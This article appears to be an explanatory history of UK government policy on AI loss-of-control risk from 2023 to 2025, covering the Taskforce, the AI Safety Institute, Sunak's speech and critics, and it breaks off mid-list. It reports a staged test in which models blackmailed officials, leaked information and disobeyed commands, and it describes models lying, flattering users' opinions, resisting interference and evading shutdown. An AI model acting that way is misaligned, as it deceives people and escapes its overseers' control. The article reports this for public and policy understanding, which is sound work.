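# The UK government and the risk of losing control of AI, 2023–2025: why ministers took up the warning and why they played it down

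## Loss of control and the government bodies that dealt with it

In British policy on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people become unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems. It could happen because people hand over too much, or because the systems act against human oversight. The House of Lords Library, the research service of Parliament's upper house, noted in a briefing for a January 2026 debate that computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the early days of their field. It became a matter for prime ministers in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister, raised it in a speech on 26 October. Six days later his government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and it set up a public institute to test the most advanced models. Labour took office in July 2024 and spoke mainly of growth, and in February 2025 it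 renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 another Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, put human control of AI back at the centre of policy.

### Frontier AI and the three groups of risk

Before the summit, officials had to decide which AI systems it would cover. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The systems that meet this definition change as the technology advances. In 2023 they were mainly large language models, which learn by predicting the next word across huge quantities of text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excluded AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because it cannot do many other tasks.

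Officials then sorted the risks under three headings. Societal harms included a flood of unreliable information, disruption to jobs, and bias that models pick up from their training data. Misuse meant people using AI to help design biological or chemical weapons, break into computers or spread disinformation. Officials listed loss of control last and hedged their claims about it most, calling its catastrophic form "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

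Headings such as societal harms, misuse and loss of control overlap. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that does otherwise is misaligned. Officials pointed out that a biased model is in that sense misaligned, though they classed bias as a societal harm. A terrorist's instruction to a system to escape human control would fall under both misuse and loss of control.

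The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not state government policy or the views of the eight experts who reviewed it, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is therefore good evidence of what officials were willing to publish before the summit, but weaker evidence of what ministers believed.

### Two routes to loss of control

The first route, which the House of Lords Library calls passive loss of control, is that people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until it is hard to take them back. This can happen with ordinary systems that are not hostile. The UK government gave an example from medicine, where algorithms had misdiagnosed patients in the United States and recommended wrong prescriptions. Organisations still gave such systems more to do, because they were cheaper than human judgement or at least as good overall. People also tend to trust a machine's answer over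 their own doubts, a habit known as automation bias, and firms that keep a person in charge of every decision may lose out to firms that do not. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, taking decisions back becomes harder. It also becomes riskier if the systems have changed the things they manage in ways that nobody fully understands. Society could then end up in a state that few people wanted, without any developer having intended it.

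In the second, active route, an AI system itself works to reduce human oversight. Officials said in 2023 that for this to happen, the system must be both disposed to act that way and capable enough to succeed against the people trying to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from misalignment. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so training may leave a system with a goal they did not intend. Many goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so a system that consistently pursues its goal may resist interference even though no one told it to.

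The House of Lords Library describes a test in which researchers placed AI models in an imaginary company and gave them harmless business goals. Under pressure, models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The test provides evidence about the first condition, disposition, but only in a staged setting. It doesn't show whether a model could succeed against a real organisation with real safeguards.

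In 2023 the UK government found only early signs of the second condition, capability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that had a built-in opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. Models had some skill at finding weaknesses in software. None could yet survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help, although AI agents (systems that carry out long sequences of actions on their own) could do some of the tasks involved. The two routes can also combine, because a system has less power left to take if people have already given it a good deal.

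Many of the experts whom officials cited thought loss of control very unlikely, and some complained that the subject distracted from harms already happening. Many others thought it a real possibility, and perhaps a permanent and catastrophic one. Part of the disagreement was about timing. In some surveys the median machine-learning researcher gave more than a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, but critics disputed the surveys, and many researchers did not expect it within twenty years. The House of Lords Library reported around the start of 2026 that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. It also quoted the government's own institute, which had reported in December 2025 that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving.

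### The bodies and their masters

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AI policy throughout 2023–2025. The minister in charge, usually called the Technology Secretary, answered to Parliament for it. Michelle Donelan held the post in 2023.

Ministers set up the Taskforce mainly to promote economic growth. They first announced it in March 2023, in a review of foreign and security policy, and announced its initial funding on 24 April in the government press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Its job was to build British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and to spread their use, starting with pilots in public services. Ministers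 justified it with forecasts of higher productivity and output. Donelan did make safety and reliability the priority, but because, in her view, the public and business would adopt only what they trusted, and the press release does not mention loss of control.

By the autumn the emphasis had shifted towards risk. On 7 September ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written ministerial statement of 19 September, says the new name recognises the Taskforce's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". Its chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, had an advisory board that included Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The civil servants who worked alongside its researchers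 reported, through a senior official, to DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, who is accountable for its spending. The Taskforce was therefore connected politically to Downing Street and administratively to DSIT.

The Frontier AI Taskforce kept that name for about eight weeks. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee on 2 November that it was becoming a more permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, whose mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Institute's first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to prepare to test powerful new models before companies released them. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the Institute's launch remit, which ranged from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity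 losing control of AI.

Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the Taskforce's safety research and testing went to the Institute, while policy staff in DSIT kept the search for public-sector uses of AI and the effort to strengthen British capability. The growth half of the Taskforce's original purpose was therefore outside the Institute's remit under the Conservatives, before Labour came to power.

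The Institute was part of DSIT and answered to the Technology Secretary. It was not established by an Act of Parliament, but in January 2025 the government said it intended to make the Institute a statutory body, according to the House of Lords Library. The AI Security Institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Two other bodies played smaller parts. The Government Office for Science, which works under the government's chief scientific adviser and advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet, published its own report on the future risks of frontier AI in October 2023. In their response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers credited the reports from that office and DSIT with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. DSIT also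 set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to monitor all AI risks. The function works with the Institute to reduce them, including loss of control.

### What the government had said before spring 2023

The UK government had raised the subject before Sunak became prime minister. In September 2021, under Boris Johnson, the Office for Artificial Intelligence published the *National AI Strategy*, which has a short section on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". The section opens with a commitment to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a misaligned AI with roughly the range of human abilities. The next sentences cover dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes, targeted misinformation and attacks on infrastructure.

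Two of the ten actions at the end of that chapter follow from the commitment. Officials were to coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety, and to work with the security services, defence and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. Ministers also promised to consider AI, both narrow and more general, as "a top-level security issue". The government had therefore officially linked advanced AI to national security more than three years before the Institute put "Security" in its name.

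On 29 March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out its policy proposals. The paper has 127 numbered paragraphs but only one sentence on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. That sentence is in a box about a proposed central unit for monitoring risk, and it lists "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" alongside biosecurity as examples of high-impact, low-probability dangers.

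A separate box illustrates the risks that ministers had in mind:

- a pornographic deepfake
- a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity
- a credit-scoring tool with a racial or gender bias
- household devices that record conversations
- AI-made disinformation
- automated cyber-attacks

None of the six is a case of loss of control. Alignment comes up once in the body of the paper, as something developers were "exploring" and an important area of research.

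Ministers planned no new legislation at first, and they judged specific rules for foundation models "premature" because such rules might stifle innovation. But they raised the possibility of legally requiring companies to report models above a certain size, which the government could track by the computing power used in training.

On this evidence, official interest in the long-term risk was lower in March 2023 than in September 2021. The comparison is a little unfair, because the white paper was a plan for regulators and the earlier document was a general strategy. Still, the government had already put the idea in writing, and any account of 2023 has to explain how it rose from one sentence in a box in the white paper to a Prime Minister's speech in under seven months.

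### Chronology and the questions in dispute

The table includes the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out a new government's plans for legislation, and a warning from MI5, the domestic security service. Scully (2023), a junior minister at DSIT, gave Parliament the dates of Sunak's speech and the summit.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Ministers publish the white paper on AI regulation | UK government |
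| 24 April 2023 | Ministers announce £100 million for the Taskforce | UK government |
| 7 September 2023 | The Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce | UK Parliament |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak gives his speech on AI | Scully |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit | Scully |
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute | UK government |
| 17 July 2024 | The King's Speech reaffirms Labour's plan to regulate the most powerful models | House of Lords Library |
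| 13 January 2025 | The AI Opportunities Action Plan appears | House of Lords Library |
| 11 February 2025 | Britain does not sign the Paris AI summit statement | House of Lords Library |
| 14 February 2025 | The Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | House of Lords Library |
| 16 October 2025 | The head of MI5 warns of AI that may evade human control | House of Lords Library |
| 18 December 2025 | The Institute publishes its Frontier AI Trends Report | House of Lords Library |

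People still disagree about why ministers took up the warning in 2023, why their successors said less about it from the summer of 2024, and whether that second shift was a change of policy or only of language. Speeches and names are evidence of language, while budgets, research programmes and bills are evidence of policy. The two can differ, since a government can stop mentioning a danger while still funding research on it, or repeat a warning without ever legislating.

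## The view that ministers acted on expert warnings

The simplest explanation of the government's response in 2023 is the one ministers gave. Leading scientists and the companies building the most advanced models warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the British state could not check whether they were right. A responsible Prime Minister therefore had to take the warning seriously, be open with the public about it and build a team that could test the models. Rishi Sunak made this case in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023. His government published three papers alongside the speech, so readers can compare what he said with what officials thought the evidence supported.

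### The warnings of spring 2023

Around the end of March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in AI development. They wrote that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google so that he could talk more openly about the danger. He told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI systems would learn how to manipulate people by drawing on everything people had written. Even if the systems could not pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". STV News reported both warnings in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, an article about a third warning, which Sunak quoted in October.

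The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to open discussion and show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. More than 350 people had signed by the next day, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

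The statement is so short that its signatories did not have to agree on how extinction might come about. It could follow from loss of control, for example, or from a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Bengio, who signed, told the Associated Press that he was mainly concerned about people exploiting the technology to destabilise democracies, mount cyber-attacks and spread disinformation, all of which are forms of misuse. The statement is good evidence that prominent people thought the stakes were very high, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about loss of control.

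On the same day, Sunak shared the statement on social media and told broadcasters that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. He had met the heads of the same three companies six days earlier, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

### A government without its own experts

The claim that the state could not check such warnings is the best documented part of the government's account. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, published on 7 September, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that when he arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience in frontier AI and had paused a PhD to join the department in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, he had a team with more than 50 years of such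 experience combined, some of it gained at DeepMind and Microsoft.

Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, since otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase in his speech seven weeks later. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

Officials also had technical reasons to doubt that developers' assurances were enough. In the discussion paper published with the speech, DSIT explained that an ordinary programmer writes instructions for each behaviour, while a frontier developer sets up a learning process that produces a model with hundreds of billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a set of rules. Testing was ad hoc and had no established standards, and users often found abilities that tests before release had missed.

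This fits what ministers went on to build. The Taskforce and the Institute both examined models, which is a sensible response if the problem is ignorance. But a government that cannot test a warning cannot tell whether it is sound or exaggerated, so its ignorance is a reason to investigate the warning, not to believe it.

### The risk passage in Sunak's speech

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the three papers, one of them an assessment by the intelligence agencies, provided "a stark warning". He then named four dangers in this order:

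1. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons.
2. Terrorist groups could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale.
3. Criminals could exploit it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse.
4. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely.

Sunak mentioned loss of control last, after weapons, terrorism and crime, which are all forms of misuse. He described loss of control as unlikely but did not say how likely the other dangers were.

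He said it would come through "the kind of AI sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'", a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task. His officials' account was broader and included passive loss of control through quite ordinary systems. He picked the version of the risk that was both the most dramatic and the furthest from the models of 2023.

He then quoted the extinction statement in full, introducing it with "indeed", as though it confirmed what he had just said about losing control, although the statement does not mention control. He also described the signatories as "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". Many of them were, but the Center for AI Safety had divided them into AI scientists and "other notable figures", and it put Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the second group.

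Sunak immediately qualified the warning. He said this was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He added that there was a real debate, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that, however uncertain and unlikely the risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers gave warnings.

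Sunak ranked loss of control last but spent most of his time on it. He used about 160 words on it, including the quotation and the qualifications, and about 40 on the three kinds of misuse. Some of that imbalance is natural, since a disputed claim takes longer to state fairly than a familiar one. Listeners would still have found extinction the most memorable part of the passage.

It is less clear whether losing control of AI was the speech's main message. Chan's (2023) report for the Associated Press opened with Sunak's warning against regulating too fast and mentioned extinction only after weapons, terrorism and crime. The UK government's press release for the papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, quoted parts of the speech in advance, but none of the lines about losing control.

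Officials did make loss of control a top priority in the plans for the summit. The same press release named two risks as the summit's focus, misuse by non-state actors and loss of control. It listed bias, election disruption and online safety as subjects the summit would "also include". The discussion paper put societal harms first and loss of control last. The government released the two documents together, and the evidence does not explain why their order of priority differs.

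### What officials wrote in the three papers

In *AI Safety Institute*, a later progress report, Hogarth (2024) recalled that ministers had taken the "unusual decision" to publish a paper on AI risk that included previously classified information. The aim was to ground the summit in evidence.

DSIT's discussion paper gives the most developed argument. It treats active loss of control as requiring an AI system to have both the disposition and the capability for it, so a sceptic can reject the conclusion by denying either. Officials reported doubts about both.

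Experts who warned that AI systems might be disposed to escape human control could point to many laboratory cases in which systems had pursued goals their developers did not intend. A malicious user could also give a system the goal of preserving itself, and some people regard highly advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. Some researchers doubted that anyone could judge how plausible such scenarios were, while others thought AI development was heading towards loss of control by default.

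Among the early signs of capability, the most concrete concerned manipulation. Besides the online study of people who wrote with an opinionated model, officials gave these examples:

- A companion chatbot built on GPT-3 quickly won users' trust, and one user called himself "happily retired from human relationships".
- Language models tended to answer as if they shared the user's stated opinions, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.
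- Models could keep up a coherent lie in simple deception games, and larger models lied more persuasively.

The pattern with size is worrying because developers were building ever larger models. Still, a model that echoes a user's politics by guessing what the user wants to hear would need many other abilities to gain and keep control of anything important. Officials judged that current capabilities were not sufficient to pose significant risks. They added that a catastrophe would require AI systems to be given or gain control over something like military or financial systems.

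*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the UK Government Office for Science, reported the results of six months' work with more than 50 experts. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, though many experts considered this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

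The office described three ways this might happen. A self-improving system might pursue its goal in a way that harmed people and resist correction. One company might get so far ahead that many important systems came to rely on its model and then failed together. Or people might come to depend irreversibly on systems they did not understand. Only the first involves an AI that works against its overseers. Experts named several abilities that would raise the risk, including autonomy, evading shutdown, self-improvement and cooperation with other AI systems. They also named situational awareness, which could lead a model to behave well in training and differently in use.

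Experts also disagreed widely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and they defined it in different ways. The office collected estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. In surveys taken between 2011 and 2022, the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance ranged from 2040 to 2068. The office warned that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies needed investors to believe in the power of their models. It also doubted that focusing on AGI was productive, since a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything.

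Government scientists also wrote five scenarios for 2030 to help policymakers test their plans. Only one, "Advanced AI on a knife edge", centres on losing control of AI, the danger that Sunak linked to extinction. In it, a company releases a system that it calls AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether the system has recognised the test and is hiding things. The other four deal with job losses, widespread crime and fraud, AI that disappoints its investors, and autonomous open-source agents that cause accidents and help attackers.

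The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments and covered only about the next 18 months. Officials expected generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. They judged that digital risks such as cyber-attacks and fraud were the most likely and would have the highest impact. The paper also covered manipulation of the public, failures in infrastructure that relied on AI, and instructions for building weapons.

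Annex B does not include loss of control among its risks. It comes closest in saying that the unpredictability of AI systems could lead to unexpected risks, and that experts disagreed about whether generative AI was a stepping stone to AGI. Its short horizon may fully explain the omission, since almost nobody expected humanity to lose control of AI by 2025. But Sunak had mentioned the intelligence assessment just before his four dangers, and his audience could easily have assumed that it covered all of them.

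The table compares his list with the papers.

| Danger in Sunak's list | What officials expected | Their main caution | Does Annex B cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI could help attackers gather knowledge | Current systems had limited impact, and experts disagreed about the size of the risk | Yes |
| Terrorism | AI could help with propaganda, recruitment and planning | Terrorists would still need physical supplies for sophisticated attacks | Yes |
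| Crime | Criminals would very probably use AI for scams, fraud and ransomware | They were less likely to create new kinds of malware by 2025 | Yes |
| Loss of control | Officials could not rule out an existential threat | Many experts thought it highly unlikely | No |

Sunak put weapons first and without qualification, although officials were cautious about them, and put ordinary crime, the risk they were surest about, third. He followed the papers closely in hedging about loss of control, and his phrase "some experts think it will never happen at all" matches the "never" at the end of the range of AGI dates. The strongest point in favour of the view that ministers were passing on what experts had told them is that they published evidence that made the risk look so doubtful. They would hardly have done so if they had simply wanted to frighten people.

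The word "unlikely" in Annex A should not be read using the probability scale in Annex B. That scale is for intelligence analysts, who use "highly unlikely" for a chance of 10 to 20% and "remote chance" for 5% or less. In Annex A, government scientists were summarising other people's opinions, and elsewhere they described the same view as "very low likelihood". A 10% chance of human extinction would be an emergency, but neither Sunak nor his officials gave a number for loss of control.

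### The sceptics and the argument from severity

Several academics objected that the government was reasoning about the distant future without evidence. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) collected their reactions on the day. Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, said that extrapolation often gives results no better than random, and that there was little to gain from thinking about long-term risks "without any supporting data". He wanted researchers to study harms that already had data, such as the dangerous behaviour of some driverless taxis in San Francisco, and said the lessons might then help with longer-term risks.

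Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, called existential fears "misplaced". He thought AI was several stages of development away from being able to go out of control, and he saw no credible path to it becoming sentient. The official argument did not depend on sentience, so his point about it does not refute that argument. He also worried that biased AI systems could shut people out of finance and education, where AI was already helping to decide who got access, and this concern is harder to answer.

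Officials had conceded part of this in Annex A, where government scientists wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had feared that the summit would be mostly about "far-fetched long-term risks", but was relieved that the papers gave more attention to known, near-term ones.

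A House of Lords committee reached a similar view in February 2024. According to Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'*, the committee found that fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It also accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks, and it asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) records its complaint that the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". The committee's assessment of the risk was therefore quite close to that of the government's own scientists, but it disagreed with ministers about how much attention a remote possibility deserved.

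Sunak replied that the severity of a risk can outweigh its improbability. The usual way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of a harm by its extent. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 million deaths is as bad as the certainty of 60,000. A Prime Minister who thinks extinction very unlikely can therefore still be right to spend money on preventing it. To refute him, sceptics would have to show that the probability is close to zero or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

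The argument is weak because it depends on a probability that the government did not have. "We cannot rule it out" is compatible with one chance in ten and with one in a billion. Without a figure, the same reasoning would justify action against any catastrophe someone can describe, and it does not show how much action is enough. The government had taken a different attitude in its white paper of March 2023, writing that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

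The argument works better for what ministers did than for extinction policy in general. They spent £100 million on a team to test models, and in the same speech Sunak described almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. They did not propose a halt to AI development or even a law. Spending a modest sum to find out how large a danger is can be worthwhile even if the danger proves small. Some sceptics accepted this. Hogarth quoted Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, who welcomed the Institute because he hoped it would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies".

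### Why the change came so quickly

The government's account explains the timing less well. Sunak's "most unlikely but extreme" is nearly the same estimate as the March white paper's "high impact but low probability". The official estimate of the danger's likelihood had barely changed in seven months, so it cannot explain why the subject became so much more prominent.

Specialists had noticed the line in March, though few people outside the field had. A researcher associated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge called it "encouraging". Hayward (2023) described the government differently in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*. Writing the day after the extinction statement, Hayward contrasted the signatories' warning that everyone might die with a British approach that was "keenly light touch".

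Technical progress explains some of the change. Officials noted in the discussion paper that GPT-3.5 had scored below most people on calculus questions and that GPT-4, which OpenAI released only months later, scored around the human median. But ministers already knew in March that progress was fast, since they wrote in the white paper that language models had developed "beyond expectations" over the previous four years.

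The extinction statement of May 2023 cannot have prompted the government's first steps. The Government Office for Science began its work with experts in April, and ministers announced the £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April, five weeks before the statement. Ministers first justified this money mainly as a way to promote growth, but by October Sunak was describing it as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". Because he had committed the money before the statement, the sum does not show how much the statement influenced him.

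Defenders of the government's account can still reply that the warnings were themselves new evidence. Who is worried matters a great deal to a minister who cannot read a technical paper. Hinton had left Google to speak, and company heads were saying in public that their own products might be extremely dangerous. It is reasonable to take a risk more seriously when people of that standing start to warn of it, even without new experiments. Their warnings explain the rise in attention between March and June better than anything in the three papers does.

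This view doesn't explain why ministers listened to these experts in particular. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that serious researchers, many of them women, had been raising the alarm about AI for years. In her view, Sunak and others became interested only when "powerful men with ties to big tech" began to talk about risks. Ministers may miss earlier warnings and still respond sincerely to a later one. But in 2023 experts were warning about bias, fraud, weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction, and many of them thought extinction the least likely of these. Ministers who deferred to experts could have made any of these dangers a focus of the summit.

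## The view that AI companies and a small circle of advisers set the agenda

Critics who shared Véliz's suspicion thought that loss of control became a concern in Downing Street because a few entrepreneurs, researchers and company heads who already took the risk seriously could talk to the Prime Minister. Some of these people then designed the Taskforce, joined it or promised it the models it was to test. Critics added that the focus suited the largest developers, since a government worried about future catastrophes had less time for the harms AI was already causing. Public records support much of the claim about whom ministers heard, but it is harder to prove that the policy served the developers' interests.

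### An essay, an adviser and a meeting

In April 2023, two months before the government appointed him to chair the Taskforce, Ian Hogarth warned in a Financial Times essay that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), a short introduction to the essay, reproduces an example that Hogarth took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the example, the United Nations asks a powerful AI system to make the oceans less acidic and requires that the by-products are not toxic and do not harm fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

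Ministers almost certainly knew of these views when they chose Hogarth. Critics saw him as an industry man because he invested in AI start-ups. But in his essay he asked companies to slow down, cooperate, spend more on alignment and accept some government oversight, which few investors do. He also wrote that AI was already harming specific groups of people.

Matt Clifford was involved even earlier. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. When the UK government announced funding for the Taskforce on 24 April, it said Clifford would advise the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary on developing it until they found a chair. TIME reported in 2024 that he had helped design the Taskforce and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the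 top AI firms. He later became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, who was Technology Secretary while Michelle Donelan was on maternity leave, joined them. According to the UK government, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary measures the companies were considering. The three men agreed to work closely with the Taskforce.

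TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. But the extinction statement came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known of it in advance, or the two sources may have confused separate events.

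If Sunak raised the subject himself, he already knew about it before he met the company heads that day. Somebody had presumably briefed him, but neither TIME nor the government has said who.

The dates fit the critics' story. On 24 April ministers presented the Taskforce mainly as a way to promote growth. They met the companies a month later, and on 18 June they made safety research "a key focus", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. But Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement fall in the same eight weeks, so the dates cannot show whether ministers were responding to private lobbying or to public warnings.

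### Money and authority

Ministers wanted Hogarth to have the same "delegated authority" as the vaccine taskforce, so that he could make decisions quickly without taking each one through the department. He had a direct line to the Prime Minister, and his director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running Sunak's domestic private office. A critic can fairly say that this gave a newcomer from the technology industry unusually direct access to the top of government. Hogarth's Taskforce still had to follow Treasury spending rules.

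In April ministers said the £100 million would go on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. On 12 September Hogarth told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that he was spending it mainly on researchers. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from that session is the best record of how he defended the Taskforce in its first months.

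Hogarth's circle had a great deal of the Prime Minister's attention but controlled very little of Britain's research money. At the same hearing, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, described the Taskforce's funding as £100 million over five years, while UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, had about £7 billion a year. On those figures, the Taskforce's annual cost was equal to about 0.3% of that budget. Lawrence was nervous about "all this attention on quite a small investment".

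### Who joined the Taskforce

DSIT had only one frontier AI researcher at the start, so almost all of the Frontier AI Taskforce's technical advisers had to come from outside the department. In its progress report of 7 September, the Taskforce named the first people and organisations it had chosen: seven board members, two academic researchers and six outside organisations. The table sorts them by the field they came from.

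| | Alignment and AI safety | National security and cyber-security | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Paul Christiano | Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ; Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security | Yoshua Bengio, deep learning; Matt Clifford, business; Helen Stokes-Lampard, medicine |
| Researchers | David Krueger | None | Yarin Gal, machine learning |
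| Organisations | ARC Evals, Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research | RAND, Trail of Bits | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The even split does not fit the view that the body was packed with believers in AI catastrophe, though it depends on some judgement calls. Bengio is a deep-learning scientist, but he had signed the extinction statement, and moving him to the first column would make it the largest. The count also leaves out Hogarth, whose essay would put him in that column too.

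The critics have a stronger case about the people who did the technical work. The Taskforce listed five places where its other researchers had gained experience: two companies (DeepMind and Microsoft) and three safety groups (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI).

Several of the outside organisations were also close to the companies or to each other. ARC Evals had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without help, an ability that matters for loss of control. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded after running a team at OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement in May, and by September the Taskforce had asked it to help reach the wider scientific community. It was an odd choice for that role if ministers wanted to know how scientists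 as a whole saw the danger, because it had already taken a public position on the question.

The circle widened during the autumn. By 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cyber-security and deceptive behaviour by AI. *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, by the technology trade association techUK, lists nine of them. Three of the nine were new: Gryphon Scientific, which works on biosecurity, and two British AI firms, Advai and Faculty. The Taskforce also announced two senior recruits in its second progress report. Jade Leung, a specialist in the governance of frontier AI, came from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury was an expert in evaluating social harms.

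### The links to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do that, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, paid for much of the early research on how to prevent one. In autumn 2023, journalists began to ask how much the movement had shaped British AI policy.

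Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) set out the links in most detail, using research by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. It also directed readers to a story in Politico, a political news outlet, about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans. Its main findings were these:

- Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies and had helped Bengio's institute in Montreal obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy.
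- Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and shared a home with its executive director, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time.
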